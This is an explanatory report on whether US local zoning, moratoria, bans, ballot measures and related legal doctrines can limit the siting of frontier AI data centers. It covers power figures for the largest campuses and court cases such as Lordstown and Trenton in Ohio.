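# Can Local Land Use Law Limit Where Frontier AI Data Centers Are Built?

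## Frontier data centers and the local permission they need

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, the largest of which now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Frontier compute is the computing capacity used to train and run the most capable models. In the United States, a company that wants to build a data center for frontier compute on a new site usually needs permission from the town, city or county where the land lies.

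Land use law governs that permission, mainly through zoning, the local law that divides land into districts and sets which uses each district allows and on what terms. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes growing opposition to new data centers, especially at the local level. Residents complain of higher electricity rates, strained water supplies, noise and dirty air. But if a county board can keep out a campus that a leading AI company needs, its power also matters to people who want AI development slowed or governed. How far that power reaches depends first on the law, and then on what developers do after a refusal.

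### Training clusters and IT power

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts its training data well. One chip would take far too long, so developers spread the work over many thousands. In each round, every chip processes its share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips that train one model on one fast network, usually at a single site.

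Speed of communication is also why the chips are so close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a late-2025 explainer from a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses a standard Nvidia rack as its example. The rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large cooling units outside the building release the heat. These units, along with backup generators and an electrical substation, make the campus large. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres.

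Frontier AI data centers have little need to be near their users. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Developers therefore build where they can get power, which in the United States has often meant the Midwest and the South. Their wide choice of sites will put local governments at a disadvantage.

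Epoch's best guess in late 2025 was that training at a single site would remain the norm for about two years, though it said this was far from clear. A single site is simpler to run and needs regulatory approval in only one place, while several sites make it easier to use spare power in different locations. If developers do spread training out, each campus will still need its own permission, but any one refusal will set them back less.

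The usual yardstick for these places is IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware, in megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overhead come on top. Engineers call the ratio of total power to IT power "power usage effectiveness", or PUE. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives a PUE of 2 as typical of very small data centers, where only half the electricity reaches the computing equipment. Large AI campuses do much better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, and then calculates:

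total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power needs a supply of roughly 1,200 to 1,400 MW. Sources differ in which figure they report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) counted total facility power, while the institute's 2026 rankings count IT power.

Nearly all public figures for IT power are estimates. Where Epoch AI knows the number of chips on a site, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. Otherwise it counts cooling units and fans on satellite images and infers how much heat they can remove. It also reads permit files. Companies must apply to local authorities for permits before they build, so county databases hold some of the best public evidence about frontier compute. An air permit, for instance, often lists every backup generator and its capacity.

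### The largest sites

Epoch AI now covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of IT power. With cooling and other overhead the total comes to 20.4 GW, against a peak demand of 11 GW for New York City. The latest update date that the institute gives for the database, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, is November 23, 2026. These are the five largest sites:

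| Site | Owner | Place | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Abilene, Texas | 824 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | New Albany, Ohio | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Atlanta area, Georgia | 636 |

Together the five account for 4.4 GW, more than a quarter of the combined figure. The order of the top two is recent and somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the top two differ by less than that factor.

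The list is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and it finds small sites harder to spot than large ones. A big campus also may not hold one big training cluster. A company can run many jobs there at once or split the site among several users, and some of the chips will be used to run models for customers instead of training them. The figures therefore measure frontier compute in the broad sense and give an upper limit on what any one training run at a site could use.

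Campuses also grow in stages. Abilene went from 618 to 824 MW on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. A developer may still need permits for later buildings while it is running the first ones, so local officials can have more than one chance to decide.

### Who has authority over land

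American states have a general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare, known as the police power, which includes control over land use. Local governments have only the land use authority that the state gives them, either through statutes that authorize zoning or through home rule, a broader grant of power to act without specific permission from the legislature. The zoning power may belong to a city or town within its limits, a county for the land outside them, or, in parts of the Northeast and Midwest, a township. States can often narrow or withdraw the authority they have granted.

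The federal government generally does not zone land. It controls its own land and regulates specific activities that a project may involve, such as building nuclear reactors or interstate gas pipelines and filling wetlands. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that state and local authorities typically decide where data centers can be built because each one occupies a single compact site. Even for power plants, the Federal Power Act leaves most siting authority to the states.

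Congress could probably change this. According to the news service Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, Congress could regulate where data centers are built directly under its power over interstate commerce, or it could override state and local limits on them (preemption). No court has yet decided whether data centers fall under the commerce power. The anti-commandeering doctrine also limits Congress by forbidding it to order state legislators or executive officials to act in certain ways.

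The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, but its legislative framework so far would leave states' zoning laws standing, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports. An executive order of December 2025 had also exempted data center laws from the planned federal override. But the same order directs agencies to look for federal money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that provision has no exception for data centers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes this gap, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had noticed. The administration's position could also change. In a June 2026 trade press discussion that the law firm Bracewell (2026) reproduced, lawyers expected that Washington might try to preempt local bans, as it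 had in fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines.

### The approvals a campus needs

Zoning is one approval among several, and different bodies grant them.

| Approval | What it covers | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Rezoning, site plans, and conditional uses (uses that need a case-by-case decision) | City, town, township or county |
| Building permits | Construction and safety codes | Usually the local government |
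| Air | Emissions from backup generators and on-site gas turbines | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
| Water supply | Cooling water, where the campus buys it | Local water utility |
| Water discharge and wetlands | Wastewater, stormwater, fill in protected waters | State agency or the federal Environmental Protection Agency for discharges; usually the Army Corps of Engineers for fill |
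| Grid connection | Whether the grid can carry the new demand | Local utility or regional transmission provider |

A campus with its own power plant needs more: state siting approval as a rule, and a federal license if the plant is nuclear.

Most data centers have needed only a modest air permit. Virginia had over 660 data centers in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service counted 184 construction-stage air permits for them, the vast majority for diesel engines that run only when the grid fails. A campus that burns gas around the clock for its main power emits far more and can face the stricter rules for major sources of air pollution.

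Water can give a town a second source of leverage over a project. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a 100 MW data center uses about 190,000 gallons a day on site. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used 29 percent of the city's water. A developer can reduce the town's leverage by using air-cooled equipment, which evaporates much less water.

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. A utility studies whether a new customer would endanger supply on the hottest and coldest days of the year. If it would, the customer waits for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. There is no uniform federal process for these studies. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, ordered the regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to show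 that their rules handle large new customers properly or to propose better ones. Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own power. They intend to do this for 25 percent of planned capacity, according to an industry database that Lawson and colleagues cite, but very little of that capacity was running by mid-2026.

States can halt projects at these other points without using zoning. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers (the industry's word for the largest class) for up to a year. In August, the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited all the data centers then seeking a grid connection. County approval therefore does not guarantee that a campus will be built. The question here is how far a county's refusal can prevent one.

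### The argument in seven steps

The case for local land use law as a limit on frontier compute runs as follows:

1. Frontier training needs large sites, and those sites need local permission.
2. A local government may lawfully refuse that permission.
3. The refusal survives a lawsuit by the developer.
4. The refusal survives the state legislature, which may try to override it.
5. Too few suitable sites escape local zoning to make the refusal pointless.
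6. Refusals add up to less frontier compute, or later frontier compute, instead of moving projects elsewhere.
7. Less or later compute serves the aims of AI governance.

Each step can fail separately. A new state statute may take away a town's right to refuse. A county may win in court and in the state legislature, but the developer may still build forty miles away. Refusals may slow the growth of compute yet fail to help, or even hinder, the safe development of AI. The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Steps two to four depend on statutes and court decisions, which vary from state to state. Steps five and six are about land, power and money, and the last step is a judgment about policy.

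The first step looks fairly solid on the evidence above. All five of the largest sites are huge campuses in American communities, and mainly state and local governments decide where such campuses can be built. Its weak spots are that developers might spread training over several smaller sites and that some land is not subject to local zoning.

An argument with seven steps can easily fail even when each step is likely to hold. If each step has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 48 percent chance (0.9^7). At 80 percent per step, that drops to about 21 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real probabilities.

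Someone who hopes to slow frontier AI needs all seven steps in the chain, but residents who want to keep a campus off the farmland next door need only the first four, because for them a project that moves to another county is a success.

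## What a local government can do to a proposed data center

A county that wants to keep out a frontier campus has several tools, which differ mainly in how much freedom they give it to refuse. If the zoning code already allows data centers on the land, county staff may have to approve any plan that meets the written standards. If the developer needs a change to the code or the zoning map, the county can usually decline to make it.

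### Making rules and applying them

Rezoning land and rewriting the zoning code are legislative acts. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), and since then courts have generally let such decisions stand when their merits are "fairly debatable". A county board can refuse to rezone a farm without proving that a data center would do harm, but it must follow the state's procedure, which usually means public notice, a hearing and a recommendation from a planning commission. Some states also require the decision to fit the county's comprehensive plan, its long-term plan for growth.

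Approving a site plan is an administrative act. The plan shows where the buildings, roads, substation and drains will go, and reviewers compare it with the code. A developer whose plan meets every standard is entitled to approval, and a judge reviewing a denial will want to know which standard the plan failed.

Conditional uses fall in between. Many states call these decisions quasi-judicial because the board must base its decision on the evidence it hears about a single project, somewhat as a court would. The categories vary by state. Oregon, for instance, also treats the rezoning of a single parcel as quasi-judicial.

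The distinction also affects what voters can do. In many places they can force a referendum, a vote on whether a law the council has passed should stand. Some places also allow initiatives, in which voters propose a law themselves. Both usually apply only to legislative acts.

A dispute in Ashville, Ohio, was partly about this point, as Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains. In April 2026 the village council approved a summary of terms with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant. Most of the terms were not binding, but a binding one exempted the project from the village's moratorium. When residents petitioned for a referendum, the village's fiscal officer refused to forward the petition, arguing that the resolution was both an emergency measure and administrative. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the officer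 to forward it because the council had not explained why the project could not wait the 30 days that an ordinary resolution takes to come into force, and because a village officer may not decide whether an act is administrative. The court left that question to the county board of elections. Voters rejected the terms in November, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a summary of results from the election tracker Ballotpedia.

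### The tools, from weakest to strongest

The table gives the usual position. State law varies, especially on what a locality must put on the record.

| Tool | Room to refuse a project | Record the locality needs |
|---|---|---|
| By-right approval with standards | Very little | Written standards, and a denial that names the one the plan fails |
| Conditional use | Moderate | A hearing, evidence about the project and usually written findings |
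| Refusal to rezone | Wide | Notice and a hearing; in some states, reasons tied to the comprehensive plan |
| Overlay district | Wide when the locality draws it, then only what its text allows | As for rezoning, for the mapped area |
| Size or power cap | Wide when the locality sets the number, then almost none | As for a change to the code; studies that justify the number help in court |
| Moratorium | Wide but temporary | Often a stated problem, an end date and a plan for new rules |
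| Ban | Complete | As for a change to the code, with reasons strong enough for a likely lawsuit |

By-right approval was the norm in established data center markets until recently. Capstone's investor analysis, *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition*, says that most counties there left much of the review to staff before 2025, and that many prominent ones repealed by-right zoning that year. Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end it in September 2026, according to Urbano (2026) in the weekly briefing *Data Centers*.

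A locality that keeps by-right approval can still tighten its standards for height, noise or setback (the distance between a building and the property line). These rules affect a large campus's design more than they prevent its construction. If OpenAI's 875-acre site in Abilene were a square, a 500-foot setback on every side would still leave about 615 acres to build on. The same setback would leave no buildable land on a square seven-acre lot, about the size of the site of a planned data center in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. Strict setbacks therefore restrict small urban data centers most, and those matter least to frontier compute.

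Making data centers a conditional use gives officials discretion over each project. The code lists general criteria, such as compatibility with neighboring land and enough water and road capacity, and the board judges whether the project meets them. The board can also attach conditions, such as limits on when the operator tests its generators. To refuse a project, the board needs evidence. Courts give considerable weight to a noise study or a letter from the water utility, but little to widespread opposition from residents unless they testify to specific effects.

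In practice, officials often use their discretion to bargain. *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that four cities have negotiated comprehensive development agreements. One of them, St. Louis, obtained about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed project. Such a deal does not help someone who wants less compute.

Refusing to rezone is probably the most useful tool against a frontier campus, because much of the land that developers want is farmland that would need rezoning. The lobbying and research firm MultiState judged in March 2026 that protests and zoning denials of specific projects had been even more disruptive to developers than moratoria. A denial affects a project that a company has already spent money on, while a moratorium may cover a town where nobody planned to build.

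An overlay district adds rules to part of the zoning map, on top of those of the ordinary district. It can exclude data centers or allow them. *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of a policy toolkit from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the buildout, cites Atlanta's ban on data centers in its Beltline overlay district. Frederick County, Maryland, created a 2,615-acre overlay to show where data centers could go, and opponents then gathered over 21,000 valid signatures for a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

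### Caps on size and power

A local government can cap the size or energy use of data centers instead of judging each proposal individually. Groton, Connecticut, first passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. Longmont, Colorado, adopted an ordinance capping data center energy use, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Trenton, Ohio, voted in November to ban data centers that need more than 25 MW, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a similar limit on December 15.

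Even a fairly generous power cap excludes frontier compute. A cap of 25 MW is about 2 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. If the cap applies to total demand, as Trenton's and Mandan's appear to, cooling counts against it, and a facility with a PUE of 1.2 could have only about 21 MW of IT power.

Floor area is a less precise measure because AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones, so two buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of computing. Groton's limit is low enough that this hardly matters. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or slow data centers, says the largest facilities often exceed a million square feet, which is 80 times Groton's threshold. But a town that set its limit at 200,000 square feet might admit far more computing than it expected.

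A developer could also try to split a campus into pieces that each stay below the limit. Mandan's measure deals with this by counting the combined demand of multiple data centers. For anyone concerned specifically with frontier AI, one advantage of a power cap over a full ban is that it still allows the small facilities that hospitals, banks and universities use.

### Moratoria

Under a moratorium, a local government stops accepting or deciding applications for a fixed period, usually while it writes new rules. Edmond, Oklahoma's moratorium bars the city from accepting rezoning or building permit applications for data centers. On November 9, the council voted 5–0 to extend it until the end of June 2027. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood 2026) describes this and several other cases. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and a 135-day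 one then passed 7–5. Boise approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November, although it had no applications for any.

Localities usually justify a moratorium by pointing to gaps in their codes. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) lists other grounds, including strain on infrastructure, water supply and the need for environmental review. Requirements vary by state. Maine limits a moratorium to 180 days at a time, and the town must find either that development would overburden public facilities or that its existing rules cannot prevent serious harm. North Carolina requires a statement of the problem, an end date and a schedule of work to be done during the moratorium. A California city can adopt a 45-day urgency moratorium by a four-fifths vote and extend it to a total of two years.

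A moratorium often spares projects that are already under way. Charlotte's city council unanimously passed a 150-day moratorium in June 2026 that does not affect existing projects. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) reports that it came after residents had organized against two planned data centers in the east of the city.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) argues that most local moratoria are pauses for drafting new standards, not disguised bans. The drafting can take longer than planned. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, and in November its council sent part of the proposed rules back to the planning commission after more than three hours of debate. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause achieves little unless officials use it to gather data and get more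 information from developers. That is good advice for a town that wants better terms. If the aim is to slow AI, the delay itself has some value, provided it holds up a campus that a developer was about to build.

### Bans and ballots

Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, held the best-known vote on a ban. On June 2, 2026, 88 percent of voters approved Measure NDC, which the city had put on the ballot. The measure amends the land use part of the city's general plan to prohibit data centers. McGuireWoods calls it the first permanent ban that American voters have approved. A supporter quoted by the magazine Governing said that future councils would not be able to overturn it, even if developers paid for the campaigns of friendlier candidates. *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, from the California planning newsletter CP&DR, described at least one affected project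 as nearly ready to build. But that project's developer had already withdrawn in March, so the vote mainly blocked later proposals.

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. In 27 cases they passed a restriction or a statement of opposition. In the other 13 they rejected something that would have helped data centers. Bonatesta breaks the 40 down as follows:

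| Voters passed | Number | Voters rejected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial bans | 12 | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Full bans | 5 | Rezonings | 4 |
| Six-month moratoria | 3 | Permission to build in one area | 1 |
| New zoning for unincorporated land | 2 | Terms with a developer (Ashville) | 1 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | | |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | | |
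| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | | |

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that limits had won 46 of 47 votes that year by mid-November. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Among 40 of the measures, nine were purely advisory and 21 were in Ohio.

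These results show how data centers fare once they are on a ballot, but not how a typical town would vote. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, reports that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia knew of in September had come from citizen petitions. Organized opponents therefore picked most of the places. Even so, 40 out of 41 is extremely lopsided, and officials elsewhere have surely noticed.

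Opponents often struggle to get a referendum onto the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition against a 600-acre campus because it lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge ruled that voters in Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive for a data center.

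A referendum can also backfire. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a new data center ordinance they considered too weak. Because the petition would have suspended the ordinance for about five months, the council repealed the ordinance, temporarily leaving the city without its new rules.

### How many localities have acted

No official register of local moratoria exists, and counts differ widely. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) has the best-documented recent count, based on a dataset from FracTracker Alliance, an organization that maps oil, gas and data center development. As of August 2026 the dataset held nearly 700 local measures, and localities had enacted 84 percent of them, or somewhat under 600. That figure includes zoning updates and other restrictive ordinances, so there are fewer moratoria and bans. *Nearly 500 communities across the country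 have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gives a later count, from October 7, of only moratoria and bans. About 500 moratoria and bans is a reasonable estimate for this fall.

Counts from other trackers range from 76 to 632. The low figure, which Route Fifty reported in August, comes from the National League of Cities, whose list is not meant to be exhaustive. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the high figure. Its publisher is a company that scans the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments and sells the results. Permanent bans are much rarer than pauses. The League had found only three by August, and the November votes added five full bans.

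Five hundred is a small share of the country's nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, though not all of those have zoning power. The measures are also poorly placed to limit frontier compute, because only a quarter of those in Tilton's analysis are in rural areas, while two-thirds of new data centers are planned for rural communities. Tilton suggests that part of the gap may exist because cities have had data centers for longer, and adds that rural opponents often lack local newspapers and early information about projects.

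### A 1 GW campus on farmland

Suppose that a developer wants to build a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power on 900 acres of farmland. The land lies outside any city, in a county that zones it for agriculture and allows data centers only in industrial districts, as a conditional use. The project then has to pass these points:

1. **The application.** If the county has a moratorium in force, its staff will not accept the application. The county can also adopt a power cap or a ban before the developer files. Here it can stop the project without ever judging it. The developer's way around is to ask a neighboring city to annex the land, where state law allows that, and apply to the city instead.
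2. **Rezoning.** The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the county board votes. A simple "no" normally ends the matter, because a landowner has no general right to a more profitable zone. This is the county's strongest position.
3. **A referendum.** If the board says yes, opponents in many states have a few weeks to collect signatures. In Wilmington, Ohio, they needed 1,122 and filed 1,529 against the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion data center. Voters rejected all four rezonings in November.
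4. **The conditional use permit.** The board can still refuse, but now on evidence about this particular campus. Its own earlier vote makes that harder, since it has just decided that the land suits industry.
5. **Public money.** Many developers ask for tax breaks or bonds. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled a referendum for December 1 on bonds of up to $55 billion for a data center project. Denying the money does not forbid construction, although it may make another county more attractive.
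6. **The site plan.** Reviewers can demand changes to drainage, noise barriers or the position of the substation, and each round takes time. They cannot reject a plan that meets the code because the county has come to regret the rezoning.
7. **Building permits.** These turn on construction and safety codes. The county may be able to change the rules for later stages of the campus, unless an agreement or state law protects the whole project.

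If the land had already been in a district that allows data centers by right, the second, third and fourth points would not apply, and the county would lose most of its power. Trenton had opened an industrial district to data centers in 2025. By the time its voters adopted the 25 MW cap, the developer Prologis held a zoning certificate for a 250 MW project and said it had spent more than $42 million (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote.

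## When a developer can build despite local opposition

Prologis argues that Trenton's voters acted too late to stop its data center. This is a vested rights claim, one of several ways a developer can ask a court to set aside a local refusal. A developer may also argue that a town has unlawfully excluded a legitimate use or violated the federal Constitution. A developer that proves a vested right can normally go ahead with the project, but one that proves a taking of its property usually wins only money.

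### Vested rights

A vested right is a developer's protected right to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier date. That date varies by state, according to a client alert from the law firm Vorys. Some states protect a developer who has submitted a complete permit application or received a permit. Others require both an official approval and substantial spending in good faith. Vorys considers the issue especially important for data centers, because developers commit so much money to land, engineering and utility connections before they start to build.

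These are the general rules in six states, all of which have exceptions:

| State | What fixes the rules | Main weakness for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Filing the first permit application for the project | State law exempts some kinds of local rules |
| Pennsylvania | Filing a land development plan | Protection for an approved plan lasts five years |
| New Jersey | Filing an application for development | The application must contain everything on the town's checklist |
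| Ohio | Filing an application for a permit | Steps before the application may not count |
| Virginia | A significant official approval, then substantial spending in reliance on it | Money spent before the approval does not count |
| Michigan | A building permit, then substantial construction | Land purchases, plans and site preparation do not count |

If a county adopts a ban the day after a developer files a complete application, the ban probably comes too late to stop that project in Pennsylvania, but in Michigan the county may still have months to act. A campus built in stages is also more exposed to new rules in Michigan, because a permit for the first building does not necessarily protect later ones. Developers therefore like to sign development agreements, in which a local government promises not to change its rules for a set number of years.

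The filing rule, which would also protect a large campus, decided a recent case in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. The city adopted new data center zoning in October 2026, and on November 12 its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center whose developers had applied before the change. According to Giella, the chairman told the hearing that the commission had to judge the plan by the old ordinance. Residents objected, but the state's planning code gave them few grounds to block the project. The developers still need state approvals for their sewer and stormwater plans before they can get building permits.

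### Lordstown and the unfinished application

Ohio's filing rule comes from *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), a dispute over an apartment building. The Ohio Supreme Court held that an owner secures the right to a permit "upon the filing of the application for the permit." In *State ex rel. Bristolville 25 Developer v. Lordstown*, the court had to decide whether a company that had only started the process could rely on that rule.

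Bristolville planned four three-story data centers on industrial land in Lordstown, a village in northeastern Ohio. The Business Journal's *Developers petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown data center project* puts the cost at $3.6 billion. The company bought the land in February 2025 and delivered a draft site plan on October 20, when village law still allowed data centers. The next day the zoning administrator replied that the review could not begin until the council had decided on a pending ban. On November 3 the council voted 6–0 for the ban.

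Bristolville then asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to perform a legal duty. While the case was pending, the village replaced the ban with a six-month moratorium, which it later extended through the end of 2026. WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer's legal action in Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the village argued that repealing the ban might have resolved the developer's claims. In December 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case against the village and told both sides to submit evidence.

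The village won unanimously on October 20, 2026, exactly a year after it received the plan. Court News Ohio, the court's news service, explains the ruling in *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). Lordstown's code requires a developer to complete a site plan review and win the planning commission's approval before applying for a zoning permit. Bristolville had only begun the review, so the village had no duty to consider its proposal. The court added that Bristolville's arguments might have created such a duty if the developer had completed the required steps.

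Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, welcomed the decision as a precedent that lets each community decide what it wants (Coupland, 2026, *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center*). That overstates the decision, because the court did not hold that a moratorium defeats a completed application, and its remark about Bristolville's arguments suggests that a moratorium might not.

Still, the ruling gives Ohio villages considerable latitude. Village officials run the review that a developer must finish before it can apply, so they may be able to adopt a moratorium while the developer waits for their comments. At the meeting where it approved its moratorium, Lordstown's council also voted down a contract, estimated at about $50,000, for an outside engineering firm to start reviewing the plan, according to WFMJ's *Lordstown Council approves six-month pause on new data centers*. A court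 could well be less deferential to a village if it saw such a decision as deliberate stalling.

A village must also follow its established process when it changes its zoning rules. Bristolville cited a 1941 case, *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold*, in which a city council had passed an emergency ordinance to block a commercial building. The court ordered the city to grant the permit because the council had not followed its process for zoning changes. The precedent did not help Bristolville, but it might help a developer if a local government passed a moratorium without the required notice or hearing.

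Ohio has more than 100 data center moratoria, according to Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). The developer K-Nova II has asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village of Commercial Point vote on the company's site plan despite an 18-month moratorium. Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court* reports that, in its petition, the company accuses officials of breaking state zoning law.

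### Trenton's vote and a project already under construction

Trenton's residents had to go to court before they could vote. In July 2026 they filed a petition for a charter amendment with 336 valid signatures. The city council rejected it, reasoning that the petition needed signatures from 10 percent of all 8,197 registered voters, or 820. Five residents sued, and the company building the data center, Trenton Data Center Campus, joined the case on the council's side.

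The Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the residents on September 1. Law.co's *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The state constitution bases the 10 percent on votes cast at the last general municipal election, and only 1,277 people voted in 2025, so the residents needed 128 signatures. The city argued that home rule let it read its charter differently, but the court answered that the constitution prevails over a city charter.

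This is a low bar for amending a city's charter. Opponents elsewhere in Ohio have reason to prefer charter amendments, especially because the court ruled later that month that a citizen initiative to add data center rules to Wilmington's zoning code could not go on the November ballot. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) lists that decision.

About 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved the amendment that set the 25 MW limit. By then Prologis had been receiving approvals for more than a year. According to the company's timeline, as given by Giella, the city began approving plans in September 2025, issued the zoning certificate on December 16, and kept granting permits while a neighbor appealed the site plan the following spring. The neighbor lost in June. Prologis now argues in federal court that the amendment is unconstitutional and that, in any case, the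 city cannot apply it to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project."

Prologis looks strong on the second point. Bristolville never applied for a permit, whereas Prologis has its zoning certificate and says it has spent over $42 million. If those facts hold up, they would probably meet even the stricter states' requirements. Opponents could reply that a permit issued unlawfully generally gives no vested right, and that a valid one protects only the work it covers. Lawyers for residents demanded on November 9 that the city revoke the certificate, but the neighbor's failed appeal makes it harder to show that the approvals were unlawful.

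The residents also doubt that the city wants to win. WVXU's *Trenton residents ask Ohio Supreme Court to weigh in* (2026) reported that the city council had tried to keep the measure off the ballot and that in August the city was seeking to annex 600 acres for another possible data center. On November 19 a group of residents asked to join the lawsuit. Their lawyers argued that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*, 2026). The city has said it will defend the suit.

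If Prologis wins only on vested rights, it can finish its own project, but the limit still applies to later ones, including anything on the 600 acres. If the court strikes down the amendment itself, the limit disappears for everyone. A city that wanted more data centers might not fight hard to keep the vested rights claim separate from the challenge to the amendment. *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported on November 16 that construction was continuing.

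### Exclusionary zoning in Pennsylvania

A developer with no vested right can sometimes challenge the ban directly as exclusionary zoning, which unlawfully shuts a legitimate use out of a whole municipality. Many states let a town exclude an industrial use if the town has a plausible reason, but Pennsylvania and Michigan are stricter.

In *Uniformity vs. Authority*, an article in a magazine read by Pennsylvania's local officials, the lawyers John Walko and Finn Skovdal explain that the state's planning code requires each municipality to provide for all legitimate uses. They count data centers among those uses and think a total ban would probably fail. To challenge a ban, a developer must first show that the local code excludes a legitimate use everywhere in the municipality. The municipality must then justify the exclusion on grounds of public health, safety or welfare.

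The remedy makes this claim dangerous for a township. Walko and Skovdal warn that a winning developer might be able to build anywhere in the municipality. This slightly overstates the risk, because a court considers the developer's particular site and plan and can leave reasonable safety rules in place. But a township that loses does give up control over the location, and may end up with a campus beside a school or on its best farmland. It could have directed the developer to an industrial district if it had opened one to data centers instead of banning them entirely.

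A Pennsylvania municipality has several ways to protect itself:

- It can allow data centers in at least one suitable district. The developer then has to show that the code excludes them in practice, which is harder.
- It can plan jointly with its neighbors. A court then considers whether the whole planning area provides for the use.
- It can declare its own code defective and take 180 days to repair it, during which it need not consider new landowner challenges. This matters because the state supreme court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that municipalities lack the power to adopt ordinary zoning moratoria.
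- It can question whether the developer has a real project. A state appellate court ruled that the developer of an industrial facility in Northampton County had no right to zoning approval if it could not identify a future tenant, according to Law360's *Pa. Landowner Not Entitled To Approval Of Factory On Spec*. Some data center developers also seek approval before they have a customer, though it is not clear how far the reasoning extends to them.

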